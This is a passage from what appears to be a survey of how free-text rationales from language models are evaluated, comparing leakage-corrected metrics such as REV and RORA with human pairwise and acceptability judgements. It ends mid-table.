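This quantity is called conditional V-information. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of T5 Large on a dataset's gold labels and human rationales. One copy, g′, sees only the vacuous rationale, and the other, g, sees the vacuous rationale and the real one. The score of a single rationale is then

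REV = log g(y | r, b) - log g′(y | b).

Using natural logarithms, a rationale that raises the label's probability from 0.60 to 0.90 scores log(0.90/0.60), or 0.41. One that leaves it at 0.60 scores 0, and one that lowers it to 0.20 scores -1.10. The label y can be a model's own answer, right or wrong. Unlike a count of correct predictions, the score changes when the model's confidence changes, even if its prediction stays the same.

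Another model produces the vacuous rationales used as a baseline. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, with the answer "refrigerator", the vacuous rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." For e-SNLI, the researchers filled in a template stating that the first sentence implies, contradicts or is unrelated to the second, then paraphrased the result automatically.

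The REV paper compared its metric with LAS and RQ on ECQA, using human rationales, vacuous ones, and three sets from a T5 model. For one set, the model explained the gold label. For another, it chose an answer and then explained it, and for the third, it wrote a rationale and then chose an answer. All three metrics ranked the human rationales highest. LAS and RQ also gave the vacuous ones high scores, while REV gave them low scores.

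For 230 of the questions, three crowdworkers judged each rationale, except the vacuous ones. They decided whether it justified the answer and, if so, rated how much information it added beyond the question and answer, from 0 (none) to 3 (enough). A rationale that most workers thought did not justify the answer got -1. The human rationales scored highest, followed by T5's explanations of gold labels, its answer-first rationales and its rationale-first ones. REV ranked the four sets in the same order, but LAS and RQ reversed the last two.

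This is modest support, since only four averages were ranked and REV's scores for the two sets in dispute were close, at 0.584 and 0.560. REV did better on 250 explanations that GPT-3 had written for gold labels in Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues' experiment. For 80% of them, whether REV was positive matched the workers' judgment of whether the explanation supported the label. LAS and RQ were often uninformative. They were exactly zero for 56% and 60% of these explanations, respectively, because the prediction was the same with and without the explanation.

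REV can still give individual rationales strange scores. Asked what is likely to happen if you do housework all day, T5 answered "get tired", with a rationale that was little more than the statement that getting tired is likely if you do housework all day. REV should score a restatement of the question and answer at zero, but this rationale, which is nearly that, got 1.36, well above the average of 0.79 for human ECQA rationales.

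The baseline may be part of the reason. REV's evaluators do not see the question separately, so they have to work out which words of the baseline sentence are the answer. A rationale that only restates the question could help them do so without explaining anything, because a model can compare the two and see which words the baseline sentence adds. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that restating the question, with no answer or reason, earned a REV score of 0.436.

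On yes-or-no questions the baseline has the opposite problem. "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" gives away that the answer is yes, so an evaluator trained to use such sentences gains little from a real rationale. This may also explain why human rationales scored only 0.075 on e-SNLI, where the baseline states the relation between the two sentences. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the score to the rationales themselves, most of which they say follow templates and contain no reasoning.

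### RORA: training an evaluator to ignore leaks

Jiang and colleagues dropped the vacuous baseline and compared the rationale with the question alone. They then had to stop the evaluator from using leaked answers, which they did in three steps.

1. **Find the leaking words.** They train a small, simple model to predict the label from the rationale alone, and calculate how much each word contributes to its predictions on average over the dataset. Words above a threshold count as leaks. The model is deliberately weak, so that it learns shortcuts such as "the answer is" and not the reasoning.
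2. **Write counterfactual versions.** They blank out the leaking words and have T5 fill the gaps once for each possible label. "The answer is True" might become "The answer is False". Words that do not depend on the label usually come back unchanged.
3. **Train an evaluator on all the versions.** Each version keeps the original question and the original label. The evaluator therefore sees "The answer is False" attached to questions whose answer is true, and learns that the phrase is useless. An extra term in the training objective, called invariant risk minimization, penalizes the evaluator unless the same way of predicting works best on every version of the data.

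The RORA score is the log-probability that this evaluator gives to the label, minus the log-probability that a model gives it from the question alone. Deleting the leaking words would be easier, but the gaps can also leak the label. In English, for example, an unexpected form of the main verb after a gap suggests that a negation was deleted, and a model can learn to associate this with the answer "no".

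The researchers tested the method on StrategyQA, using the dataset's facts as human rationales. They also wrote versions that leaked the answer and had four language models explain the gold labels. Three crowdworkers rated each model's rationales for 229 questions on the scale from -1 to 3 that Chen and colleagues had used.

| Rationale | RORA | REV | LAS | RQ | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
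| Human facts | 0.115 | -0.038 | 0.024 | 0.138 | – |
| Human facts plus the answer | 0.119 | 0.145 | undefined | 0.406 | – |
| Vacuous restatement | 0.043 | -0.005 | 0.131 | 0.376 | – |
| The answer only | 0.038 | 0.147 | undefined | 0.406 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.283 | -0.066 | 0.161 | 0.316 | 2.69 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.253 | -0.083 | 0.215 | 0.311 | 2.32 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.100 | -0.035 | 0.084 | 0.121 | 1.16 |
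| Flan-T5 Large | 0.061 | -0.013 | 0.027 | 0.071 | 0.39 |

Adding "The answer is True" to the human-written facts barely changed their RORA score but nearly tripled their RQ score. The bare answer also scored higher than the facts on REV. When the researchers removed all three steps from RORA and kept only the comparison with the question, the bare answer scored 0.673, close to the maximum of about 0.69 for a yes-or-no question on which the baseline model can only guess.

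RORA and REV differed less on ECQA. Both ranked the human rationales highest, then vacuous ones, then the bare answer. RORA's scores were 1.30, 0.325 and 0.025 respectively. LAS and RQ scored the bare answer at least as high as the human rationales. RORA gave CoS-E's rationales 0.398, not far above the vacuous ones, which fits Sun and colleagues' finding that most CoS-E rationales add no background knowledge.

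For individual StrategyQA rationales, RORA had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the crowdworkers' ratings, compared with 0.03 for REV. But REV was a weak comparison because it ranked the four models in nearly the reverse of the order people did. RQ and the stripped-down version of RORA both ranked the models in the same order as people did, so the correction for leakage was unnecessary for ranking these four models. The correction matters when some rationales leak the answer much more than others, or when a developer trains a model to raise its score and the model could learn to leak the answer.

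The first step also relies on a distinction that is hard to draw, because a word can predict the label either by giving the answer away or by being part of a good reason. *READER* (2026), for example, detects AI-written text and writes a rationale for each verdict. A classifier that saw only the rationales recovered the verdict 99.97% of the time, and 99.82% of the time after the researchers removed the words for "AI" and "human". These results don't show whether the remaining words were leaks or evidence. RORA assumes that whatever a weak model can exploit is a leak, so it could penalize a rationale for stating a simple reason in predictable words.

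Its scores also depend on its settings. When the penalty was too strong, the evaluator ignored useful content as well, and every score fell towards zero. The researchers could easily see the right range in these experiments because they had planted the leaks themselves. However, the ranking of the four language models stayed the same over a wide range of settings.

### Dependence on the evaluator and its training

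These scores depend on the evaluator model as well as the rationale. When Hase and colleagues replaced T5 with RoBERTa, the LAS of the human e-SNLI rationales fell from 4.31 to -1.09. Retraining the models from different random starting points gave one system scores of -1.31, 0.32 and 6.33 on CommonsenseQA, though the order of the systems mostly stayed the same. Human ECQA rationales had a REV score of 0.79 in the original paper, which used T5 Large, and 0.28 in Jiang and colleagues' tests, which used the smaller T5-base. Replacing T5-base with DeBERTa raised RORA's score for the StrategyQA facts from 0.115 to 0.381. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, although rankings within a paper are more stable. Four different evaluators ranked Chen and colleagues' four sets of ECQA rationales in the same order.

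The same rationales can appear to help or harm depending on the evaluator's training data. In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) gave a BERT classifier rationales that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had generated for ECQA. Without rationales, BERT answered 33.8% of the questions correctly. A version trained on human rationales scored 25.3% when given the generated ones. After further training on generated rationales, it scored 46.0%. A score based on the gain in accuracy would be -8.5 points before the further training and +12.2 after it. The negative RQ scores of T5's rationales may partly have the same cause, because their evaluator had also been trained only on human rationales.

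REV has this dependence by design, and Chen and colleagues warn that it needs good human rationales for training. RORA trains a new evaluator on each kind of rationale it scores. To add a language model to the comparison, a researcher has to generate that model's rationales for the whole training set, edit them and train another evaluator. This is hardly practical for checking a single explanation.

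All four metrics also need a definite label. RQ and LAS count correct predictions, REV uses the probability of a particular answer, and RORA edits the rationale once for each possible answer. They suit multiple-choice questions, but there is no obvious equivalent for explanations of why a poem works or why a war began, where no dataset records a single correct answer.

Newer work has used much larger evaluators without fine-tuning them, so no rationales are needed to train the evaluator. *Chart-RVR* (2025), which trains models to answer questions about charts, scores a rationale by how much it raises the log-probability of the correct answer under Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that can read images. By this measure, ordinary step-by-step rationales made the correct answer less likely, while those from the newly trained model made it more likely. But the formula has neither a vacuous baseline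 nor a correction for leakage, so a rationale that ends by stating the answer could score very well. The researchers calculated the score only for questions the model had answered correctly, which makes stating the answer even more likely to raise it.

Stronger evaluators also bring back the problem that Chan and colleagues described. If the evaluator gives the right answer a probability of 0.98 before it sees any rationale, even the best rationale can raise the natural-log score by only 0.02. Current models answer most everyday multiple-choice questions without help, so scores on the older datasets do little to distinguish a good rationale from an unnecessary one.

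Longer rationales may also score higher. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.895 between the average length of a dataset's rationales and their V-information. This is weak evidence because it compares seven datasets with very different tasks, from judging the tone of film reviews to school mathematics. Five of the seven V-information values lie within 0.005 of zero, so the correlation depends heavily on the other two.

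### False rationales and wrong answers

None of these scores measures whether a rationale is true. The false claim that basketballs are solid rubber would help a model reach the right answer just as the true explanation would. Chen and colleagues found a similar case when they scored sentences that mentioned the right answer without explaining it, taken from a database of general statements. For a question about where to put a car near your house, "Driveways are located in cars" got a REV of 0.43, close to the 0.48 for the human rationale, which says that a driveway is a place near the house where a car can go. Over 250 questions, however, the database sentences averaged 0.26 and the human rationales 1.14, so REV usually distinguished them.

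LAS and REV can also give a high score to a rationale that supports a wrong answer, because they measure how well the rationale fits the answer the model gave. This is reasonable for someone who wants to understand a model's mistakes, but a high score doesn't show that the answer is correct. Chen and colleagues scored the reasoning that GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA wrote before answering commonsense questions. GPT-3 was right 77% of the time and LaMDA 59%, yet their average REV scores were 0.92 and 0.99. For both models, rationales for right and wrong answers had similar score distributions.

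A nonsensical rationale can still get a high REV score. When the researchers added heavy random noise to T5's input for the housework question, it answered "backache". Its rationale defined backache as being unable to move backwards or forwards in a straight line, and added, "One cannot move forward if they are not able to do so." The REV score was 1.33, almost the same as for the noise-free answer.

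RQ uses the gold label to avoid rewarding wrong answers, but its score then mixes the quality of the rationale with the accuracy of the model that wrote it. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting REV alongside accuracy, which at least keeps the two measurements separate.

### Usefulness to a model and human ratings

The human studies of REV and RORA could not have exposed the problem with false rationales. The instructions in both studies told annotators that the answer might be wrong and not to let this affect their judgement. Annotators were then asked whether the explanation justified the answer, and how much information it added beyond the question and answer. These questions are close to what the metrics calculate. Agreement with the annotators is therefore good evidence that the metrics measure added information, but little evidence of whether people would find the rationales true,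 clear or convincing.

Kunz and colleagues assessed truth and validity directly and got a different result. They compared two GPT-2 models on ECQA, one trained only to write rationales and the other trained both to write rationales and to choose labels. For 200 items, three of the researchers judged whether each rationale was well formed, supported the label, was factually correct, gave a valid line of reasoning and added new information. They then measured how well a BERT classifier answered after training on each model's rationales.

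| Measure | Rationale-only model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the label | 51.3% | 32.0% |
| Factually correct | 44.3% | 33.3% |
| Valid reasoning | 28.5% | 10.7% |
| Adds new information | 12.6% | 21.1% |
| Classifier's accuracy with the rationales | 46.0% | 46.8% |

The raters scored the first model's rationales much higher on support, truth and validity, but those rationales were no more useful to the classifier. The combined model scored higher on new information, the quality closest to what REV and RORA measure. Of the rationales that added something new, 63.7% were factually incorrect. Kunz and colleagues suggest that even false additions may give a classifier helpful context.

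The study's models were small even for 2022, its raters often disagreed, and some of the combined model's rationales may have supported wrong predictions. On e-SNLI the two models differed little in ratings or usefulness, so the contrast comes from one dataset. The study also compares averages for two sets of rationales, so it does not show that truth and usefulness are unrelated across individual rationales.

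One ECQA item illustrates how a rationale could help a classifier without being a good explanation. An archaeologist sees artifacts that he knows are fake, and the classifier has to reject "painful memories" as a description of how he felt. The first model wrote "Painful memories is not a feeling", which is a sensible reason but mostly reuses words from the question and answer. The combined model wrote "A person who is in fear of being embarrassed is called a bad person." This is useless to a reader, but the researchers think that words such as "fear" and "embarrassed" could point the classifier towards a better option.

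## Pairwise preference: GPT-3's explanations against those of crowdworkers

A rationale can resemble a reference text or help a classifier even if no reader would choose it, so many researchers show people two rationales for the same answer and ask which is better. In 2021 Wiegreffe and colleagues used this method to compare GPT-3's explanations with those crowdworkers wrote for CoS-E, ECQA and e-SNLI. They chose human evaluation because earlier studies, including *e-ViL*, had found that automatic metrics often correlate poorly with human judgement.

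The researchers used a version of GPT-3 with about 175 billion parameters that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions. Each prompt contained 8 to 24 examples, each with a question, its gold label and an explanation, followed by a new question and its gold label. GPT-3 then wrote an explanation for the new question. The researchers always took the most probable next word, which gave one explanation per item.

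### The protocol

The researchers randomly sampled 250 CommonsenseQA questions, which they used for both CoS-E and ECQA, and 250 sentence pairs for e-SNLI. Three crowdworkers voted on each item, so each comparison has 750 votes. Workers saw the question, the gold label and two explanations, and chose the one that better explained the answer. Workers who found the two similar were asked to pick one anyway and tick a box saying it was close. Those who could not choose could select "both equally good" or "both equally bad". The published results combine these as ties.

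The researchers had GPT-3 explain the gold label rather than its own answer. In pilot studies, they had found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer it supported. *e-ViL* dealt with this problem by keeping only the items a model answered correctly, but that may overstate the quality of the model's explanations. It would also have removed about half of this sample, since GPT-3 on its own got only 50.8% of the CommonsenseQA questions and 46% of the sentence pairs right. Using the gold label kept the whole sample and meant that GPT-3 and the crowdworkers explained the same answers.

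Workers had to treat the gold label as correct even if they disagreed with it, and the researchers hid the other answer options. Some CommonsenseQA questions have two defensible answers, and a worker who noticed a better option might have blamed the explanation. ECQA probably lost some votes because the options were hidden, however, since its rationales also explain why the other options are wrong. One ECQA entry begins, "A cat can meow but cannot see the king." The question was what a cat can do, and "see king" was one of the wrong options. Without the options, the remark about the king makes no sense. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge a possible slight bias against ECQA, and say they did not aim to study the merits of explaining wrong options.

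The instructions also told workers to ignore minor grammar and spelling errors, such as the lower-case letters that began some sentences.

Workers had to pass a qualifying exam, and a second one for the sentence pairs. The researchers discarded and replaced the votes of anyone who worked implausibly fast, or whose removal substantially raised Krippendorff's alpha. The alpha rule excludes careless workers, but it can also exclude careful ones with unusual taste. The published alphas may therefore be higher than an unfiltered group would have produced.

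The instructions included worked examples that showed the workers what to value. In one, an explanation that people keep lanterns at home for personal use is rated better than "A house has lanterns." In another, CoS-E's actual explanation for the question, "webmath is designed to help you solve", is called nonsensical. Few people would disagree with either judgement, but the workers' votes partly reflect the researchers' idea of a good explanation.

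### The effect of the prompts

In the first round, the examples in GPT-3's prompts came from the same dataset as the explanations its own were compared with. GPT-3 copied the examples' faults along with their format, and on CoS-E it reproduced the stray phrase about rivers and valleys. For the second round, the researchers wrote their own explanations for the 115 training items used as examples and had GPT-3 explain the test items again.

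| Dataset | Examples in the prompt | Crowdworkers preferred | Tie | GPT-3 preferred | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | From the dataset | 20.3% | 34.9% | 44.8% | 0.5 |
| ECQA | From the dataset | 52.7% | 12.9% | 34.4% | 0.2 |
| e-SNLI | From the dataset | 63.6% | 11.6% | 24.8% | 0.3 |
| CoS-E | By the researchers | 7.2% | 13.9% | 78.9% | 0.5 |
| ECQA | By the researchers | 44.5% | 9.7% | 45.7% | 0.4 |
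| e-SNLI | By the researchers | 49.6% | 9.7% | 40.7% | 0.2 |

GPT-3's share of the votes on CoS-E rose by 34 points between the two rounds, although the model was the same. When workers compared its new explanations with its old ones, they preferred the new ones by 79.6% to 6.9% on CoS-E, 74.7% to 15.9% on ECQA and 42.4% to 30.8% on e-SNLI. The results therefore depend on the examples GPT-3 was given and are not a fixed measure of how well it explains things.

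The second round is also not purely a comparison between a machine and people, because GPT-3 was imitating explanations by the researchers who had designed the evaluation, while the crowdworkers were following a dataset's instructions. For example, one item pairs a description of a person jumping a horse over a broken-down aeroplane with the claim that the person is training the horse for a competition. The e-SNLI worker wrote only that the person is not necessarily training the horse. The researchers' version adds the missing reason, that the ride might be for pleasure.

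Some of the GPT-3 explanations that workers preferred were thin. For a question about the result of applying for a job, GPT-3 wrote, "Applying for a job can result in being employed, which is a positive outcome." This does little more than restate the answer and call it positive. All three workers preferred it to the CoS-E text, "being employed applying for job". Two of the three also preferred it to the ECQA rationale, which mentions the interview between applying and being employed. The ECQA rationale ends by saying that applying may not result in "the other options", which the workers could not see.

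GPT-3 is long out of date, and crowdworkers' explanations are no longer an obvious standard for newer models to reach. In *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026), a dataset about unlikely outcomes of pictured scenes, language models' explanations averaged 3.46 out of 5 for specificity, while people's averaged 2.29. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), which compares explanations by people and by language models, deliberately does not treat the human explanations as the gold standard.

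### Margins of error

On ECQA the second round gave GPT-3 45.7% of the votes and the crowdworkers 44.5%. That is 343 votes against 334. To see whether such a lead means anything, let p and q be the two sides' shares and n the number of independent judgements. The 95% margin of error on the difference p − q is then about

1.96 × √[(p + q − (p − q)²) / n].

Three votes on the same item are not fully independent, so the effective n may be less than 750. It would be 250 if the three workers always agreed, giving a margin of about 12 points, and 750 if their votes were unrelated, giving a margin of about 7 points. If we take the alpha of 0.4 as a rough estimate of the correlation between two votes on an item, the effective n is 750/(1 + 2 × 0.4), or about 417, and the margin is about 9 points. The lead of 1.2 points is far inside all three margins, so the vote on ECQA shows no winner.

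The same calculation leaves no doubt about the result on CoS-E, where the lead was 72 points. On e-SNLI the crowdworkers led by 8.9 points, and whether that exceeds the margin of error depends on n. The margin of error is about 12 points if each item counts once, and about 8 if alpha is used to estimate n as before. A new sample of sentence pairs would therefore probably put the crowdworkers ahead again. Different voters might change the result more, because only eight people cast the 750 votes on e-SNLI, about 94 each, and the formula doesn't account for their individual tastes.

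The vote on ECQA was even probably because GPT-3's explanation was better for some questions and ECQA's for others, in roughly equal numbers. If the two sets of explanations had been interchangeable, workers should have chosen a tie often or disagreed at random. But under 10% of the votes were ties, and an alpha of 0.4 means that workers agreed about individual questions well above chance. A researcher could learn more from finding out which questions were in each group than from the overall percentages.

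### Who gets the ties

Wiegreffe and colleagues summarize the second round by saying that, on all three datasets, GPT-3's explanation was at least as good as the human one more than half the time. On e-SNLI, this is true only because ties count. GPT-3 won 40.7% of the 750 votes and tied another 9.7%, for a total of 50.4%. Counted the same way, the crowdworkers' explanations were at least as good as GPT-3's 59.3% of the time, so someone who read only the summary could wrongly think that GPT-3 had matched the crowdworkers on this dataset.

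Researchers have several ways of handling ties. They can drop them, count each as half a win for both sides, or give them all to one side. GPT-3's share under each rule is as follows:

| Comparison | Ties dropped | Half each | All to GPT-3 | All to the crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E, examples from the dataset | 68.9% | 62.3% | 79.7% | 44.8% |
| CoS-E, examples by the researchers | 91.6% | 85.9% | 92.8% | 78.9% |
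| ECQA, examples by the researchers | 50.7% | 50.6% | 55.5% | 45.7% |
| e-SNLI, examples by the researchers | 45.1% | 45.5% | 50.4% | 40.7% |

Dropping ties and splitting them give nearly the same result when the contest is close and ties are few. When one side is ahead and ties are common, dropping them makes the lead look larger. In the first row, it turns a lead of about 25 points into one of 38. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a study of votes between language models, calls estimates without ties optimistic for this reason. It found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models and 21.1% among closely matched pairs, so dropping ties removes the most votes from the comparisons that are hardest to decide.

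Splitting ties treats each one as evidence that the two sides are equal, which may also be wrong. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined three large sets of public votes comparing language models, in which 30–40% of votes were ties. Ratings that ignored the ties predicted outcomes 1–3% more accurately. One possible reason is that some questions are so easy that any explanation will do, so a tie on them is weak evidence about the two writers.

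A tie between two good explanations also differs from a tie between two bad ones. *CoArena* (2026), a system that rates AI agents by people's choices between them, records "both unacceptable" under its own label because it is a judgement of quality, although the rating formula treats it as an ordinary tie. The published percentages for GPT-3 do not separate the two kinds of tie. This matters most for the first comparison with CoS-E, where 34.9% of the votes were ties and GPT-3 was imitating a dataset full of bad explanations. Many of those votes may have meant "both equally bad", and two equally useless explanations would then count as GPT-3 doing as well as a person.

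How often people choose a tie depends on the instructions as well as the texts. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), a blind comparison of human and AI tutors, instructed annotators to answer "both are equal" only when absolutely necessary. The first five annotators each used it at most twice in 30 pairs on any criterion. In *Unsupervised Explanation Generation via Correct Instantiations* (2022), Cheng, Wu and colleagues followed Wiegreffe and colleagues' method on 100 items per dataset, and about 42% of votes were ties.

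### Comparing training methods

Cheng and colleagues used pairwise votes to test a new way of prompting rather than to compare a model with people, and this has become a common use of the method. Their model had to explain what is wrong with a false statement such as "John put an elephant into the fridge." It first wrote true variants, in which John puts a turkey or a peach into the fridge, and then explained how the false statement differs from them. The variants were meant to direct the model to the relevant point, here the size of the elephant. Annotators preferred the explanations written with the variants by 37.0% to 20.3% on statements that defy common sense, and by 39.7% to 18.7% on e-SNLI. In a separate vote on which explanation expressed the point of conflict, they also favored the new method, by 34.7% to 19.3% on the statements that defy common sense and by 30.7% to 15.7% on e-SNLI.

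Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, used votes to check a model trained on automatic scores. Their method, MaRio, starts with a small T5 model that has learned to write a rationale and then an answer by imitating GPT-3. The model writes new rationales, and a program scores each one on four properties:

- **Plausibility:** another model estimates whether the rationale makes sense as a statement about the world.
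- **Consistency:** the rationale makes the gold label more probable, as in Rationale Quality but with probabilities in place of counts.
- **Diversity:** the rationale does not repeat the same runs of words.
- **Correctness:** the answer that follows the rationale is right.

The program sorts the rationales into bins by score and labels each with its bins. After training on the labelled texts, the model can be asked for rationales from the top bins.

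Human evaluation was important because optimizing a score can produce text that scores well but reads badly. When Ramnath and colleagues rewarded factual accuracy, as judged by another language model, their model learned to repeat safe statements. Asked whether a snow leopard can swim, it wrote twice that the snow leopard is a cat. When they also rewarded variety, the model began to leave its rationales unfinished.

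For the full method, three annotators compared MaRio's rationales with those of the same T5 model before this extra training. A majority preferred only MaRio's rationale on between 66.6% and 83.2% of questions, depending on the dataset. Annotators also compared MaRio with a stronger model, trained only for accuracy on those of its own rationales that led to a right answer. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the two models' automatic scores barely differed. MaRio answered 66.1% of questions correctly and the other model 65.9%, and both had a plausibility score of 0.55. But the annotators preferred MaRio's rationales on 69.65% of questions and the other model's on 22.88%, and liked both on 7.46%. These percentages are consistent with 140, 46 and 15 questions out of 201, a lead well outside the margin of error.

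Votes on separate properties were much closer. MaRio won by 49.5% to 32.6% on plausibility and by 48.0% to 37.3% on consistency. (The paper names a different rival for these two votes, apparently by mistake.) Its 47-point lead in overall preference therefore came partly from something else. The order of the questions may have contributed, because annotators gave their overall preference before they saw the correct answer and judged the separate properties afterwards. Someone who doesn't know the answer may prefer the rationale that argues more confidently. Wiegreffe and colleagues had ruled this out by showing annotators the answer from the start.

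The percentages are also calculated differently. Wiegreffe and colleagues report shares of individual votes, while Ramnath and colleagues report the share of questions on which a majority preferred one side. Counting majorities instead of votes exaggerates a lead. For example, if each of three annotators independently had a 70% chance of preferring one rationale, and none could choose a tie, that rationale would win a majority on 78.4% of questions.

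Patnaik, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) combined pairwise choices with other judgements in *It Helps to Take a Second Opinion*. They trained two variants of one small language model to write rationales and revise each other's. During training, they counted a rationale as better than another if it made the correct answer more probable. They then asked two annotators four questions about 75 items, 15 from each of five datasets.

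| Question | Result | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is the final rationale correct and useful? | Yes for 87.33% | 0.71 |
| Did revision improve the first draft? | Yes for 36% | 0.49 |
| Is one variant's draft better than the other's? | Yes for 62.67% | 0.73 |
| If so, which one? | 80.85% matched the automatic choice | 0.51 |

The last result supports scores that measure how much a rationale helps a model predict the answer, but it rests on only about 47 pairs per annotator, which gives a margin of error of about 11 points. The task may also have been easy, because many of the items have a definite right answer and the annotators could have chosen the version that reached it. In one maths problem about walking dogs, the draft multiplies 5 hours by 7 days and gets 25, and the revision corrects this to 35. Agreement on cases like that shows that the score detects errors, but not that it can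 rank two sound explanations.

The question about revision allowed only "improved" or "no improvement", so for the 64% of items rated "no improvement", the results don't show whether revision changed nothing or made the rationale worse. The study also compared only drafts by the same system, so it does not show whether people would prefer that system's rationales to those of another method. When GPT-4o answered the same questions for the full test sets, it judged revision an improvement in about 60% of cases.

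Studies of this kind now usually hide which system wrote each text. For instance, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared a model's responses to 150 requests before and after training. Three annotators saw the responses in random order, without knowing which version wrote each one. This prevents bias towards the newer version, but the study compared it only with the earlier version of the same model.

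### What a vote depends on

In Wiegreffe and colleagues' second round, as in Sun and colleagues' studies, the result depended on which explanations were used for comparison. The same GPT-3 explanations, for the same 250 questions, won 78.9% of the votes against CoS-E and 45.7% against ECQA. Comparing figures from different papers is even riskier. On e-SNLI, Cheng and colleagues' method won 39.7% of votes, about twice as many as another set of machine-written explanations, with many ties. GPT-3 won a similar share, 40.7%, but lost to crowdworkers. The studies also used different annotators and items, so these figures don't show which model explains better.

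A rationale can be better than the one it is compared with and still be poor. One question in OpenBookQA asks what plant growth may cause, and MaRio's rationale is "Plant growth may cause an uptick in the number of leaves." Ramnath and colleagues present this vacuous rationale as an improvement, and it is, because the earlier model's rationale was that growth adds new leaves and can therefore gradually reduce their number.

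The researchers also cannot tell from a vote whether a worker chose an explanation because it was true, because it was detailed, or because it was easier to read. Length is one likely influence. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.458 between the number of words in an explanation and people's ratings of it. Longer explanations may contain more of what readers need, or people may prefer longer text regardless of what it contains.

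The lack of an absolute scale helps because people use scales differently. If a strict judge gives two explanations 2 and 3 out of 5 and a lenient judge gives them 4 and 5, their scores disagree but their preferences match. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses pairwise comparison for this reason when checking a language-model judge against a person. But the preferred explanation may still not be good enough for a developer to show to users, so Wiegreffe and colleagues also had workers judge each explanation by itself.

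## Yes-or-no acceptability and the criteria behind it

Wiegreffe and colleagues collected judgements of single explanations from five sets of 250. Crowdworkers had written three of the sets, which came from CoS-E, ECQA and e-SNLI. GPT-3 wrote the other two, for the same CommonsenseQA questions and sentence pairs, after seeing the researchers' own examples. Three workers rated each explanation, giving 3,750 ratings for any criterion that every worker answered.

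### The questions

Workers first saw the explanation without the question or the answer, and judged its factual accuracy and grammar. They then saw the question and answer, and could no longer change those two judgements. The instructions included a worked example about where a lantern that is not for sale is likely to be. The answer is "house", and the explanation is that people keep furniture such as lanterns at home for personal use.

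| Question | Options | Answer in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| How true is the statement? | False, partly true, generally true, or impossible to judge without knowing more | Generally true |
| Is it grammatical? | Yes, no | Yes |
| Does it provide facts, information or reasoning not in the question and answer? | Yes, no | Yes, that lanterns are furniture and that people don't usually keep furniture at home to sell |
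| Is the new information relevant to justifying the answer? | Yes, no | Yes |
| How much information does it have to justify the answer? | Not enough, enough, too much | Enough |

The question about facts gives two scores, generality and factuality. An explanation counts as general if the worker can say how true it is without more information. For example, "the person is not necessarily training his horse" is not general, because nobody can say whether it is true without knowing which person it refers to. The factuality score covers only the explanations that workers could judge. It measures perceived truth, since it is based on the idea from psychology that people prefer the explanation that seems most likely to them and best fits what they already believe. The worked example, for instance, leniently rates the claim that lanterns are furniture as "generally true".

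The question about new information comes from a distinction in cognitive science between a valid explanation and a useful one. "A lantern that is not for sale is likely to be in a house" is valid if the answer is right, but it gives the reader no new information. Usefulness depends on what the reader needs to know, and these workers had no task that required the explanations. This could have affected their judgments, because *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations* (Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) found that people rate an explanation more highly when it supports the inferences their current task requires.

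Workers answered the relevance question only if they had found new information, since a vacuous explanation contains none to judge. They answered the question about amount only if they had found the new information relevant. Most earlier studies had combined these questions into a single rating of informativeness, which doesn't distinguish an explanation that adds nothing from one that adds something irrelevant. The researchers deliberately left "relevant" undefined, following the view that an explanation is good to the extent that people find it satisfying. For the sentence pairs, they instead asked about relevance every time.

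Workers judged overall acceptability in a separate run. They saw a question, its answer and GPT-3's five candidate explanations on one page, and ticked every explanation that adequately explained the answer. All three workers ticked one that said auditoriums on university campuses often host lectures, where a single person might be speaking. Under the lenient instructions, workers had to ignore minor errors and unfinished sentences, and accept an explanation if any part of it was sufficient, even if the rest was nonsense.

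Other researchers use different criteria. *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* uses similar questions about grammar, factuality and new information, but adds one about conciseness. Sun uses seven-point scales for coverage, non-redundancy, non-contradiction and overall quality. Explanations with elements that do not appear in the input text fall at the low end of the non-redundancy scale. An outside fact that leads Wiegreffe and colleagues' workers to answer "yes" on new information could therefore lower an explanation's score under Sun's rubric.

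### What the workers thought of the explanations

The approximate shares of "yes" answers, calculated from the published averages, were as follows:

| Explanations | General | Grammatical | New information | Relevant | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, CommonsenseQA | 95% | 100% | 55% | 75% | 75% |
| CoS-E | 40% | 35% | 55% | 35% | 5% |
| ECQA | 90% | 55% | 80% | 85% | 55% |
| GPT-3, sentence pairs | 85% | 100% | 55% | 45% | 50% |
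| e-SNLI | 80% | 95% | 60% | 60% | 85% |

GPT-3's weakness was content. Its grammar was nearly perfect, but workers found nothing new in almost half of its explanations.

The results for ECQA are harder to interpret. Workers accepted only about 55% of its explanations, compared with 75% of GPT-3's, even though ECQA's did better on new information and relevance and the pairwise vote between the two was even. Workers often marked ECQA's explanations as having too much information, perhaps because they could not see the wrong options that those explanations discuss. GPT-3's explanation may also have looked better because it appeared beside four others by the same model that were usually worse.

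A later dataset suggests that the hidden options are not the whole reason. *ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings of 3,500 explanations from workers who could see all the options. ECQA's explanations averaged 3.05 stars out of 5 and those by the newer GPT-3.5 averaged 3.20, although ECQA's contained more new information.

### Correlations with acceptability

Wiegreffe and colleagues then computed the rank correlation between acceptability and each of the other criteria, over all five sets together.

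| Criterion | Correlation with acceptability | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
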